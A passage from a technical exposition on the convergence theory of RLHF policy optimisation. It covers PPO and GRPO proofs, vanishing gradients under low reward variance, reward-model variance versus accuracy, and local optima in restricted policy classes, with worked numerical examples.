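In the two-response example with β = 0.1, gradient ascent on the logit difference z with a step size of 1 takes about 11,600 steps to get from z = −10 to z = 0 and about 265 more to reach z = 5. Natural gradient ascent with the same step size takes seven steps for each stretch. Shicong Cen and co-authors extended the linear rate to multi-step tabular problems with entropy regularisation, where the step size and regularisation strength again determine the speed of convergence.

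The exact update for a tabular policy is as hard to compute as π⋆ itself, so the method does not make RLHF easy. For a neural network, F has as many rows and columns as the network has weights, and cancelling it no longer produces a straight path to the optimum. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), the predecessor of PPO, approximates the natural gradient with second-order information and limits how far each update can move the policy. PPO instead takes ordinary gradient steps on a modified objective.

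### An exponential lower bound for plain policy gradient

When rewards arrive only after many steps, plain policy gradient can be slow even from a favourable start. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, construct a problem with at most three actions per state in which gradient ascent with exact gradients needs at least

(c₁/η) |S|^(2^(c₂/(1−γ)))

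steps to bring the average shortfall in value down to 0.07. Here |S| is the number of states, c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, and γ is the discount factor, which multiplies a reward by γ for every step of delay. Rewards lie between −1 and 1. The quantity 1/(1−γ) is roughly the number of steps over which rewards still count, and it appears in an exponent of an exponent. The theorem holds for γ above 0.96, for a sufficiently large number of states and for step sizes below (1−γ)²/5. Training starts from a uniform policy and from a uniform distribution over states, so the slowness is not due to poor exploration.

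The construction is a chain of key states, each connected to many auxiliary ones. The policy has to learn the right action in earlier states before it gets a useful signal in later ones. The first two key states take at least |S|/η steps to converge. If a key state takes T steps, the key state two places later takes at least about T^1.5 steps. Ignoring constants and the step size, ten such increases turn |S| steps into about |S|^58.

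Language model training shares several features with this example. If each token is an action, the reward model's score comes only at the end of the response, a response can run to thousands of tokens, and the number of states is enormous. The example has few actions, so the problem can arise without a large vocabulary.

The construction also has no KL penalty, and Li and colleagues suggest regularisation as one possible remedy. Unlike the construction, RLHF starts from a fine-tuned reference policy, and its episodes begin only at prompts. A language model's weights are also shared across contexts, so what it learns in one affects its behaviour in others, for better or worse. The theorem does not cover natural policy gradient either. According to Li and colleagues, the known bounds for that method do not grow with the number of states and grow only polynomially with 1/(1−γ). They take this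 as support for PPO and TRPO, which build on natural policy gradient, but the support is indirect because PPO only approximates the natural gradient. The lower bound rules out a general guarantee that policy gradient is fast on long problems, but it does not show that RLHF is slow.

### Log-linear policies

The identity ∇J = βF(θ⋆ − θ) also holds for log-linear policies, which are proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp⟨θ, ψ(x, y)⟩, if the reward is realisable. This means that r(x, y) equals β⟨θ⋆, ψ(x, y)⟩ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. F is the covariance matrix of the features under the policy, averaged over prompts. Since F has no negative eigenvalues, very small gradient steps never increase the distance between θ and θ⋆. The parameters therefore stay in a bounded region, where F is bounded away from zero in every direction that alters the policy, and the error shrinks at a linear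 rate. If no θ⋆ reproduces the reward, the argument fails and other local optima can exist.

Problems with several steps are harder because the value of an action depends on what the policy does afterwards, so the target θ⋆ moves as the policy changes. Chen, Šiška and Szpruch (2026), in *Global Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Softmax Policy Gradient Beyond Tabular MDPs*, prove a linear rate for this case, including when states and actions are continuous. They assume the features can express the action values of every policy, up to a term that depends only on the state. They also assume exact gradients and infinitely small updates, so the parameters follow a smooth curve called the gradient flow.

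The proof has to stop the parameters from drifting to infinity, where F degenerates. Chen and colleagues use the KL penalty for this purpose, and they offer two alternative conditions on the features:

- For every direction u, the actions that maximise ⟨u, ψ⟩ have zero probability under the reference distribution.
- The features are non-negative and sum to 1, and the maximisers have zero reference probability for every non-zero u whose entries sum to 0.

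Both conditions also require the features to vary continuously with the action. As θ grows in direction u, the policy concentrates on the maximisers of ⟨u, ψ⟩. If the reference distribution gives these actions zero probability, the KL divergence grows without limit. The objective never gets worse along the gradient flow, so θ cannot grow without limit in that direction. Sines and cosines of a continuous action satisfy the first condition, and Bernstein polynomials, which are smooth bump-shaped curves, satisfy the second.

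A language model satisfies neither condition. It has finitely many tokens, or finitely many responses up to a given length, and the reference policy gives each of them positive probability. If the maximisers have total reference probability q, the divergence stays at or below log(1/q) as the policy concentrates on them in proportion to their reference probabilities. Chen and colleagues give a continuous example of the same failure, in which the features are piecewise linear and the divergence levels off at log 3. Their theorem extends the linear rate to many continuous control problems but not to token-by-token RLHF. When whole responses are the actions, neither feature condition is needed because the target θ⋆ is fixed.

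### How PPO works

PPO differs from policy gradient by taking many steps on the same data. At the start of each round, it stores a copy π_old of the current policy and samples a batch of responses from it. The reward model's score normally counts as a reward at the last token, while the KL penalty adds a small negative or positive reward at every token.

To decide which tokens deserve credit, PPO uses the critic's prediction V(s) of the total reward still to come from a context s. It compares the predictions before and after each token:

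δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t).

A positive δ_t means that the token turned out better than the critic expected. The estimated advantage of the token adds up this difference and the later ones with shrinking weights:

A_t = δ_t + γλ δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …

This is generalised advantage estimation (GAE). With λ = 1 and γ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, and A_t is the reward that followed minus V(s_t). This estimate is unbiased but noisy. A smaller λ reduces the noise by relying more on the critic's predictions, but errors in those predictions then bias the estimate.

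To update the policy, PPO computes for each sampled token a the probability ratio ρ = π(a|s)/π_old(a|s), and it maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A),

where the clip function replaces values outside the interval from 1 − ε to 1 + ε by the nearest endpoint. Suppose that ε = 0.2 and that a token had probability 0.10 when the round began. If its advantage is positive, the objective rewards increases up to 0.12 and is flat beyond that. If its advantage is negative, it rewards decreases down to 0.08. Clipping does not act in the other direction. If updates on other tokens have pushed a token with positive advantage down to 0.07, its own term still pulls it up.

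*PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality* (Huang, Hsieh et al., 2023) treats the same objective as a classification problem. The objective's gradient is the negative of that of |A| max(0, ε − sign(A)(ρ − 1)), a weighted hinge loss with the sign of the advantage as the label. The loss is zero once the ratio is on the correct side of 1 by at least ε. A wrong sign matters most when the advantage is large, but an accurate critic is likely to get the sign wrong mainly for advantages near zero, where the weight |A| is small. Clipping removes the incentive to move a ratio further but does not enforce a limit, because updates for other tokens change the shared parameters and can still push the ratio past the boundary.

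PPO divides the batch into minibatches, takes a gradient step on each, and usually passes over the whole batch several times before sampling a new one. On the first step every ratio is 1, so with exact advantages the update follows the true policy gradient. Later steps are less accurate because the contexts and advantages still come from π_old. PPO is therefore not gradient ascent on J, and convergence theorems for policy gradient do not apply to it directly.

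### What researchers have proved about PPO

The published proofs simplify PPO in different places. Huang and colleagues change how the policy network learns. *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (Döring, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reuse of shuffled samples but assumes that the critic is sufficiently accurate. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyses the policy and the critic together. The table lists their main results. T is the number of policy updates (for Huang and colleagues, whole iterations) and C is the number of sampling rounds.

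| | Huang and colleagues | Döring and colleagues | Su and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy update | Improves the probabilities directly, then fits a wide network to them | Clipped gradient steps on reshuffled minibatches | Clipped gradient steps alternating with critic training |
| Critic | Wide network, trained in each iteration | Any estimate with bounded bias | Trained by regression on observed returns |
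| Kind of convergence | Global, for the best policy of the run | Stationary, down to an error floor | Stationary, together with convergence of the critic |
| Rate | Reward gap of order 1/√T | Squared gradient of order 1/√C plus the floor | Squared gradient of order T^(−2/5) |

The global result depends on separating policy improvement from network training. In each iteration, Huang and colleagues apply mirror descent to the clipped objective to obtain a target policy. Mirror descent multiplies probabilities by exponential factors and renormalises them. A network with one hidden layer then learns to reproduce the target policy's logits by least-squares regression. If the layer is wide enough and the weights stay close to their random initial values, the network's output is almost linear in its weights. The regression is then nearly convex, which avoids the local optima that a network can otherwise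 create.

This strategy goes back to 2019, when Boyi Liu, Qi Cai, Zhuoran Yang and Zhaoran Wang proved global convergence for the version of PPO that uses a KL penalty instead of clipping. Its target policy has a closed form much like that of π⋆, with π_old replacing the reference policy. In the same year, Lingxiao Wang and co-authors proved that natural policy gradient with wide two-layer networks converges to a global optimum. For plain policy gradient, they proved convergence to a stationary point, which is globally optimal if the networks can represent the necessary functions.

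Huang and colleagues assume that their network class contains the action-value function of every policy, and that no policy strays too far from the states that an optimal policy visits. They find that the clipping range ε changes only the constant in the convergence rate, because it determines how many of the mirror descent updates are active, not how large each one is. In the tabular case, they prove convergence without a rate, given exact advantages and infinitely many visits to every state and action. Their experiments on small Atari-style games and standard control tasks show that the variant can learn, but it differs greatly from RLHF training. In RLHF, practitioners train a deep transformer by taking gradient steps directly on the clipped objective, and its weights need not stay near random initial values. The variant's regression step also draws actions uniformly at random, which for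 a language model would mean continuing each text with a random token from a vocabulary of 128,000.

Döring and colleagues stay closer to the usual updates. They treat PPO as gradient ascent with an error, and they prove that the error in the direction of a step is at most a constant R times the distance that the parameters have moved since the round began. For exact advantages and K steps per round with step size η, the smallest squared gradient during training is at most about

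2Δ₀/(ηCK) + η²K²R²G²/3,

where Δ₀ is the initial gap to the best value and G bounds the length of a step direction. Taking more steps per round reduces the error left from the start but increases the error from stale data. Only the product ηK appears in this bound, so halving the step size and doubling the number of steps leaves it unchanged. Reusing data thus compensates for a cautious step size. If the step size is already near its ideal value, reuse can make convergence slower.

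With sampled data, an error floor remains however long training continues. Part of it shrinks as the batch grows, and the rest is proportional to the critic's squared bias times the squared episode length, which is a million for a 1,000-token response. Döring and colleagues describe their constants as huge and present the result as an account of PPO's structure, not as practical guidance. They assume bounded rewards and a bounded, smoothly varying gradient of log π. Their clipping discards the gradient of every token whose ratio leaves the interval, even when PPO would still push the ratio back toward it. An earlier proof by Jin, Li and Wang (2024), in *On Stationary Point Convergence of PPO-Clip*, allows the gradient of log π to be unbounded, but it also shows convergence only to stationary points.

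Training a critic alongside the policy adds a feedback loop, since a changing policy changes the values the critic must predict, and a lagging critic misdirects the policy. Su and colleagues measure the strength of this loop by a coefficient proportional to (policy step size/critic step size)², and their bounds hold if it is below 1. With λ = 1 the coefficient is zero, because the intermediate predictions drop out of the advantage. The T^(−2/5) rate requires larger batches, smaller step sizes for both policy and critic, and a smaller permitted KL divergence from π_old as the run gets longer. If these settings stay fixed, clipping leaves an error proportional to κ(1 + 1/ε)², where κ is the permitted divergence. Narrowing ε from 0.2 to 0.1 raises that factor from 36κ to 121κ, so a tighter clipping range weakens the guarantee, although the bound does not show that it harms training.

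Su and colleagues tested parts of this account on toy problems of two and eight steps. In the eight-step problem, clipping never occurred with 16 updates per batch but did with 64. With 64 updates, the interaction between critic error and clipping was about five times as large with a slow critic as with a fast one.

Su and colleagues state that their guarantees do not cover unrestricted neural PPO, and the conditions they analyse are far from those of a language model. The error from reusing a batch starts to fall only when the batch exceeds a quarter of all possible trajectories. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a single prompt has 10⁵¹⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. A second version of the theorem counts states instead of trajectories, but Su and colleagues note that treating every prefix as a separate state can also produce exponentially many states. Both versions require every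 token to keep a probability of at least p_min, which cannot exceed 1/128,000 for this vocabulary. The reuse error contains the factor 1/p_min², which is therefore at least 1.6 × 10¹⁰, unless one can verify a tighter limit on the probability ratios.

These proofs also do not cover the full RLHF objective. Huang and colleagues maximise expected reward alone, and Döring and colleagues explicitly leave out KL regularisation. Su and colleagues keep the reward fixed during training, whereas the penalty term in RLHF changes with the policy. The KL budget in their analysis limits the distance from π_old within a round but does not keep the policy near π_ref.

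Convergence to a stationary point is also a weak guarantee for a softmax policy. At z = −10 in the two-response example, the squared slope of the RLHF objective is below 10⁻⁸, so the policy would pass almost any stationarity test even though it hardly ever gives the good response. Inferring a small reward gap from a small gradient requires a lower bound on the probability of good responses. The assumption about p_min provides one, but for a 100-token response the bound is only p_min¹⁰⁰, which is less than 10⁻⁵¹⁰.

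## Flat regions of the RLHF objective

In the two-response example, the RLHF objective has no bad local optimum, but it is almost flat at z = −10. There the policy gives the bad response almost every time, so nearly all its responses earn the same reward. Policy gradient learns only from reward differences between responses that the policy produces, and here there are hardly any.

### The gradient cannot exceed the standard deviation of the reward

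Take a tabular policy and one prompt, and leave out the KL penalty for the moment. The expected reward is V = Σ π_j r_j, and its slope in the logit of response i is π_i(r_i − V). Squaring the slopes and adding them up gives

‖∇V‖² = Σ π_i²(r_i − V)² ≤ Σ π_i(r_i − V)²,

because the square of a probability is never larger than the probability. The right-hand side is the variance of the reward under the current policy. Writing SD for its square root, the standard deviation, we get

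‖∇V‖ ≤ SD.

The same steps work for the full objective J, with the penalised reward in place of r_i. If training starts from the reference policy, the penalty is initially zero, so the bound is again the standard deviation of the plain reward.

The mean reward does not appear in the bound, so the surface is equally flat whether all the likely responses are excellent or all are terrible. A small standard deviation guarantees a small gradient, but the gradient can also be small when the standard deviation is large. For example, if K responses are equally likely and half earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the standard deviation is ½, but the length of the gradient is only 1/(2√K).

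Suppose that one good response has probability 0.0001 and reward 1, and that all other responses have reward 0. The variance is 0.0001 × 0.9999, so the standard deviation is about 0.01. The true gradient is even smaller, between 0.0001 and 0.00015, although the expected reward could rise by 0.9999. If there are many other responses and each is rare, gradient ascent with step size 1 needs about 10,000 steps to bring the good response to a probability of ½. The first 5,000 steps only raise it from 0.0001 to 0.0002, whereas going from 0.01 to ½ takes just over 100. A good response that is ten times rarer takes ten times as long. In practice, this slow training is what the small Łojasiewicz constant means for policies that rarely give the best response.

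### The bound for neural networks

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a similar bound for any differentiable network that produces tokens through a softmax. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, then for each prompt

‖∇V‖ ≤ 6nB · SD^(2/3).

Here n is the number of tokens in a response, and B is the largest factor by which a small change in the parameters can change the logits in any context (the operator norm of the Jacobian). The proof uses a threshold c to separate responses whose reward is within c of the mean from the rest. Those within c contribute at most 2nBc to the gradient. By Chebyshev's inequality, the others have a total probability of at most SD²/c², so they contribute at most 4nB · SD²/c². Setting c = SD^(2/3) makes the sum equal to the bound.

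A different argument gives a sharper result. The average of ∇log π(y|x) under the policy is zero, so ∇V is the average of (r − V)∇log π(y|x), and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds its length by SD times the root mean square length of ∇log π(y|x). That vector is a sum of n token terms, each with mean zero given the tokens before it. The cross terms therefore cancel in the mean square, and each token adds at most B². This leaves

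‖∇V‖ ≤ √n · B · SD,

which reduces to the tabular bound when n = 1 and B = 1. For responses of 100 tokens and a standard deviation of 0.01, the published bound is about 28B and this one is 0.1B.

PPO does not escape the problem. Razin and colleagues treat a whole response as one action and show that the gradient of the clipped objective differs from ∇V by at most

(12nB/ε) · TV(π, π_old),

where ε is the clipping range and TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. This distance is zero at the start of each sampling round, so the bound on ∇V then holds for PPO too. They prove a similar bound for the version of PPO that uses a KL penalty instead of clipping.

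Earlier theory showed that softmax gradients vanish when a policy is nearly deterministic. Language models rarely are, since they can phrase an answer in many ways. But the gradient also vanishes for a policy that is far from deterministic if all its outputs earn the same reward, which can happen when they are different phrasings of a bad answer and all score equally low.

Using GPT-2 and T5-base, Razin and colleagues found many such prompts, with a low mean reward and almost no variation in reward, in three of the seven data sets in GRUE, a text-generation benchmark. On NarrativeQA, a question-answering task, the untuned model often continued the passage instead of answering the question. Across its prompts, the initial standard deviation of the reward had a correlation of 0.48 with the size of its change under PPO, but only 0.05 under supervised fine-tuning.

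This correlation could merely reflect poor exploration, since a policy that never samples a good answer cannot learn from it. To rule this out, Razin and colleagues used the exact gradient, which they could compute on classification tasks with few labels. They first trained each model to spread its probability over several random labels per example, then gave one label a reward of 1 and all others −1. When the label with reward 1 was not among those random labels, reward maximisation made little progress in a reasonable time. Supervised training on the same label quickly reached the maximum reward.

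### Why supervised fine-tuning helps and Adam does not

Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of recent gradients. This does not cancel the flatness, because Adam rescales the gradient of a whole batch. Prompts with more varied rewards dominate that gradient, and neither rescaling it nor raising the learning rate increases the share that comes from flat prompts.

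Larger batches make the gradient estimate less noisy, but the expected gradient is still tiny. In the worked case, a batch of 10,000 responses contains the good one about once, and averaging divides its contribution by 10,000.

Razin and colleagues tried several common remedies for flatness on NarrativeQA. PPO reached a training reward of 0.101 with default settings, but at most 0.053 with higher learning rates, 0.077 with higher sampling temperatures and 0.080 with entropy bonuses. It reached 0.537 when supervised fine-tuning came first. Higher temperatures and entropy bonuses spread probability over more responses, but there are so many possible responses that good ones receive hardly any of it. Natural policy gradient would remove the flatness in theory, but it is impractical for large language models.

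Supervised fine-tuning works because its gradient is not multiplied by the probability of the good response. Its loss on that response is −log π(good), whose slope in the good response's logit is −(1 − π(good)), or −0.9999 in the worked case. About 10 steps of size 1 raise the probability to ½, compared with 10,000 for policy gradient. Razin and colleagues prove a similar gap for linear classifiers with orthonormal inputs when all wrong labels start out equally likely. The time reward maximisation takes to classify an example correctly grows at least as fast as 1/SD², while supervised training takes at most a multiple of log(1/SD), plus a constant.

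The supervised stage can be brief, since it only has to make good responses common enough for their rewards to stand out. On NarrativeQA, a supervised stage with 1% of the labelled examples and 40% of the usual training steps was enough for PPO to reach 96% of the reward it reached after a full supervised stage. The remedy still requires somebody to supply good responses. These experiments used small models and no reward learned from human feedback, so they show that the mechanism is real but not how often it affects current instruction-tuned models.

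### Why an accurate reward model can be a slow teacher

The variance depends on both the policy and the reward model. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks correctly. Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the rewards are, whereas the variance is half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independently sampled responses. A reward model that scores three responses 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 in the right order is perfectly accurate, but the rewards differ so little that the policy gradient is almost zero.

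Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turned this observation into bounds on training time. A small gradient at the start does not by itself prove that training is slow, because the gradient might grow quickly. They show that the variance can grow only slowly when it is low, and so the gradient stays small. Under gradient flow, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

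Var^(−1/3),

where Var is the initial reward variance, averaged over the training prompts. The result covers neural networks and holds with or without the KL penalty. It applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's score. The constant depends on response length and on how strongly parameter changes affect the logits.

The guarantee is weak, since cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the minimum time only tenfold. For tabular policies, the bound is stronger and grows as Var^(−1/2). In the worked example, this stronger bound is 44 units of time for the expected reward to rise by 0.5, while the actual time is about 10,000.

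For a tabular policy, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The accurate model ranks all responses correctly but gives them nearly equal rewards. The inaccurate model gives one truly good response a reward of 1 and all others rewards near 0, with those others ranked in the wrong order. If β is sufficiently small, training time under the inaccurate model is at most proportional to 1/π(good), where π(good) is the good response's initial probability. Training can still be slow under this model, taking 10,000 steps in the worked case, where the rewards have the same form.

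Part of the contrast comes from the KL penalty. If β stays fixed while the rewards shrink, the optimum π⋆ moves towards the reference policy, so the true reward may never rise by the required amount. Without a penalty, shrinking the rewards slows optimisation but does not move the optimum.

The best reward model also depends on the policy, so a single ranking of reward models cannot predict which one will work best for every policy. Suppose A and B are both good answers, one reward model rewards only A, and another rewards only B. For a policy that gives A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.000001, the reward variance is 0.21 under the A model and 0.000001 under the B model. A policy with these probabilities reversed would learn faster from the B model. Razin and colleagues prove this dependence for families of policies that start with equal expected true reward, so it does not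 come from one policy starting out better.

### Experiments with reward models of up to 8 billion parameters

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, on prompts from the UltraFeedback preference data set. They used a strong existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward so that they could measure the true reward exactly. They then trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying the share of training pairs that came from the initial policy ("on-policy") rather than UltraFeedback ("off-policy"). They made a sixth by reducing the gaps between responses' true rewards without changing the responses' order. They put all rewards on a common scale.

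| Reward used for training | Variance under the initial policy | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Perfect ranking, low variance | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| True reward | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

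They trained the policy for six epochs with REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), a policy gradient method that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses sampled for the same prompt. Training on the perfectly accurate reward model with low variance raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. In the first couple of epochs, training on an imperfect reward model raised the true reward faster than training directly on the true reward.

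After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in the reward used for training and 0.83 with the gain in true reward. The average of variance and accuracy had a higher correlation with the true gain, 0.94, while accuracy alone had a negative one. These figures come from a handful of reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. They note that the relationship can differ for other sets of models.

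A second experiment used four public reward models of up to 8 billion parameters and several initial policies of up to 3 billion parameters from the Pythia and Llama-3.2 families. The reward model that produced the highest true reward differed between policies. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and accordingly produced the largest gains in its own score. But it was inaccurate, and those gains did not carry over to the true reward.

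High variance thus speeds up the increase in the training reward, whether or not that reward is the right one. In longer runs with imperfect reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Policies trained with accurate reward models typically reached a given true reward with less divergence from the initial policy. Multiplying all rewards by a constant does not create useful variance, because it amplifies the noise in the sampled gradient as much as the signal. In preliminary tests by Razin and colleagues, such scaling did not change the trends.

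### Dividing by the standard deviation in GRPO

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) includes a correction for low reward variance. It drops PPO's critic and samples a group of G responses to each prompt. The advantage of a response is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Unlike Adam, this division rescales each prompt separately, so it can increase a flat prompt's share of the batch gradient.

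In the worked case, dividing by the exact standard deviation would multiply the initial gradient by 100 and cut the number of steps needed to reach a probability of ½ from 10,000 to about 200. In practice, however, the standard deviation has to be estimated from each group's samples. About one in 1,250 groups of eight contains the good response. The standard deviation in such a group is 0.33, so the division only triples the update. In all the other groups, every reward is 0 and there is no update.

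*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives a formula for the GRPO update when rewards are 0 or 1, as in mathematics problems with a checkable answer. The update equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards times the difference between the average gradients of log π for correct and incorrect responses. If GRPO did not divide by the standard deviation, the factor would be the variance, so the division weakens the update's dependence on reward variation but does not remove it.

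*SocialRL* (2026) shows that, for a single prompt and a large group, dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards changes the length of the gradient but not its direction. Across prompts, it changes the objective. If p is the probability of a correct response, GRPO with large groups performs gradient ascent on the average of 2 arcsin √p instead of the average of p. This gives more weight to prompts that the policy almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. When prompts share parameters, the new weights can favour a different policy.

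Ge and Liang (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, interpret the division as adapting the step size to the local curvature. Under what they call mild conditions, they prove that the method has a better convergence rate with the division than without it, and that the gain depends on the average standard deviation within prompts. In their tests on mathematics problems, however, the normalisation schemes were statistically indistinguishable for models with 7 billion parameters. They attribute this to a lack of the variation between prompts that their theory requires for a gain.

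Other work tries to supply the missing variation. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) adds a reward for diverse answers, which produces a gradient even when all answers in a group are equally correct. That gradient points towards diversity, so it helps only if more varied sampling eventually finds better answers. *MMR1* (2025) uses reward variance to choose training prompts, based on a theorem that the expected improvement from a policy gradient step is at least proportional to the variance. The constant of proportionality depends on the model and is at most about 1/K for the K equally likely responses above. This selection uses fewer samples on flat prompts but does not make those prompts easier to learn.

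*Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) instead adjusts the rewards within each GRPO group to increase their variance while keeping their mean and order. This can still move the optimum π⋆, which depends on the size of the reward differences. For example, doubling every difference has the same effect on π⋆ as halving β. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation would cancel this uniform scaling in the advantages, so the adjustment can change the advantages only by altering the relative spacing of the rewards.

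## Local optima when responses share parameters

Flat regions delay training, but with a tabular policy they cannot make it converge to the wrong policy, because π⋆ is the only stationary point of the RLHF objective. This guarantee depends on every response having its own logit. When responses share weights, the model cannot express some policies. Even with one parameter and three responses, the objective can have a local optimum far worse than the best policy the model can express.

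### A bad local optimum with one parameter

Suppose that a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with a single feature ψ equal to −1, 0 and 1. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, their rewards are 1, 0 and 1.5, and β = 0.1. The policy is log-linear with one parameter θ:

π_θ(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(θψ(y)).

At θ = 0 the policy equals the reference policy. Raising θ favours C and lowering it favours A, but no value of θ favours both over B.

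The slope of the expected reward in θ is the covariance of reward and feature under the current policy, and the slope of the KL divergence is θ times the variance of the feature. Hence

dJ/dθ = Cov(r, ψ) − βθ Var(ψ),

and θ is stationary exactly when Cov(r, ψ)/Var(ψ) = βθ. The ratio on the left is the slope of the least-squares line through the three rewards, plotted against their features and weighted by the policy's probabilities. For very negative θ the policy produces almost nothing except A and B, so the line has slope −1 and the equation gives θ = −10. For large θ the policy produces almost nothing except B and C, the slope is 1.5, and θ = 15. Both are local maxima of J. Between them, near θ = 0.94, J has a local minimum.

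| θ | π(A) | π(B) | π(C) | RLHF objective J | DPO loss per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.99996 | 0.00004 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.93 | 1.03 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.693 |
| 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.685 |
| 2.24 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.681 |
| 15 | 10⁻¹² | 0.000003 | 0.999997 | 1.20 | 0.98 |

At the reference policy, dJ/dθ is −0.17. C is the best response, but the policy rarely produces it, so the comparison between A and B dominates the gradient. Exact gradient ascent with small steps therefore decreases θ and ends near θ = −10 with J = 0.93. To reach the better optimum, it would first have to lower J from 0.58 to 0.48, because every path from A to C in this class passes through policies that often answer B.

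The maximum of J over all policies is β log Z = 1.207, and the policy at θ = 15 comes within 0.007 of it. The restricted class therefore contains a nearly optimal policy, but gradient training misses it because of where training starts.

Now take DPO on the same problem, with an unlimited supply of comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model and equally many for each of the three pairs. The margins are −βθ for A over B, βθ for C over B and 2βθ for C over A. All three are linear in θ, so the loss is strictly convex and has one minimum. Writing u = βθ and setting the slope to zero gives

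σ(u) + σ(2u) = ½[σ(−1) + σ(1.5) + 2σ(0.5)] ≈ 1.166,

which holds at u = 0.224, or θ = 2.24. Gradient descent reaches this point from any start. The policy there gives the worst response 46% of the time, and its J of 0.68 is below even the bad local optimum of RLHF. A guarantee that training ends at the only minimum is thus worth no more than that minimum.

The comparisons of A with B pull θ down and the other two kinds pull it up. The DPO minimum balances these pulls because the loss counts every pair in the data, even if the trained policy would no longer produce those responses. Under RLHF, once the policy has settled on C, ranking A and B wrongly no longer lowers the objective. The DPO minimum here is above θ = 0.94, so RLHF training that started from the DPO policy would climb to θ = 15. A different mix of pairs can put the minimum below 0.94.

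### Which conditions exclude the example

Realisability rules out a second local optimum. If the three rewards lay on a straight line when plotted against the feature, the least-squares slope would be the same for every policy and could equal βθ at only one θ. The rewards here, 1, 0 and 1.5, do not lie on a line. The example is almost realisable in value, with a gap of 0.007, but it still has a second local optimum.

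A weaker condition is that the rewards have the same order as the feature values. The covariance of reward and feature is then never negative under any policy, so the expected reward never falls as θ rises. Reward maximisation without a penalty therefore has no bad local optima, but adding the KL term can create one. For example, if the rewards are 0, 0.1 and 1.6, the reference policy gives the third response probability 10⁻⁶ and splits the rest evenly, and β = 0.1, then J has local maxima of 0.06 near θ = 1 and 0.23 near θ = 15.

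The feature conditions that Chen, Šiška and Szpruch use for log-linear policies guard against parameters drifting to infinity. They don't rule out the worse optimum in the three-response example, because both optima there are at finite θ. Their separate assumption that the features can express the action values would rule it out. For whole responses, that assumption amounts to realisability.

Adding parameters also helps. With a second parameter that changes only the logit of B, the policy can match any distribution with positive probabilities, and π⋆ becomes the only stationary point. Training from the reference policy now ends at π⋆. The old local optimum is now on a plateau, where the gradient norm is only about 10⁻⁹ because the policy almost never produces C. Training that started there would take something like a billion steps to leave.

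### Projecting π⋆ onto a restricted class

Dymetman (2026) frames the problem geometrically in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. Since J falls as KL(π‖π⋆) grows, maximising J within any class of policies selects the one with the smallest KL(π‖π⋆). This divergence is large when π gives probability to responses that π⋆ almost excludes, but it can stay small when π omits responses that π⋆ includes.

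In the three-response example, π⋆ assigns probability 0.937 to C, 0.063 to A and about 0.000003 to B. A policy that always answers C has a divergence of 0.07 from π⋆, and one that always answers A has a divergence of 2.76. The policies between them put a lot of probability on B, where π⋆ has almost none, and have a higher divergence than either.

Dymetman focuses mainly on rewards of 0 or 1, such as those from a checker of mathematical answers. As β shrinks, π⋆ approaches what he calls the filtered model, which is the reference policy conditioned on giving a valid response, with the relative probabilities of the valid responses unchanged. If the model class does not contain that policy, he argues, a small β pushes training towards a few valid outputs, because a token-by-token model can memorise one valid sequence much more easily than it can reproduce the whole filtered distribution. He presents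 this as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem.

One example uses sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, where a sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 sequences are valid, and the reference policy produces a valid sequence about 35% of the time. The trained policy is a bigram model, so its third token depends only on the second. At β = 0.2, exact gradient ascent put 97% of the probability on the sequences (0,0,0), (1,1,1) and (2,2,2). At β = 0.1, it put 97% on (0,0,0) alone. At very small β, the total variation distance from the filtered model was about 0.67, although some bigram policy achieves 0.37.

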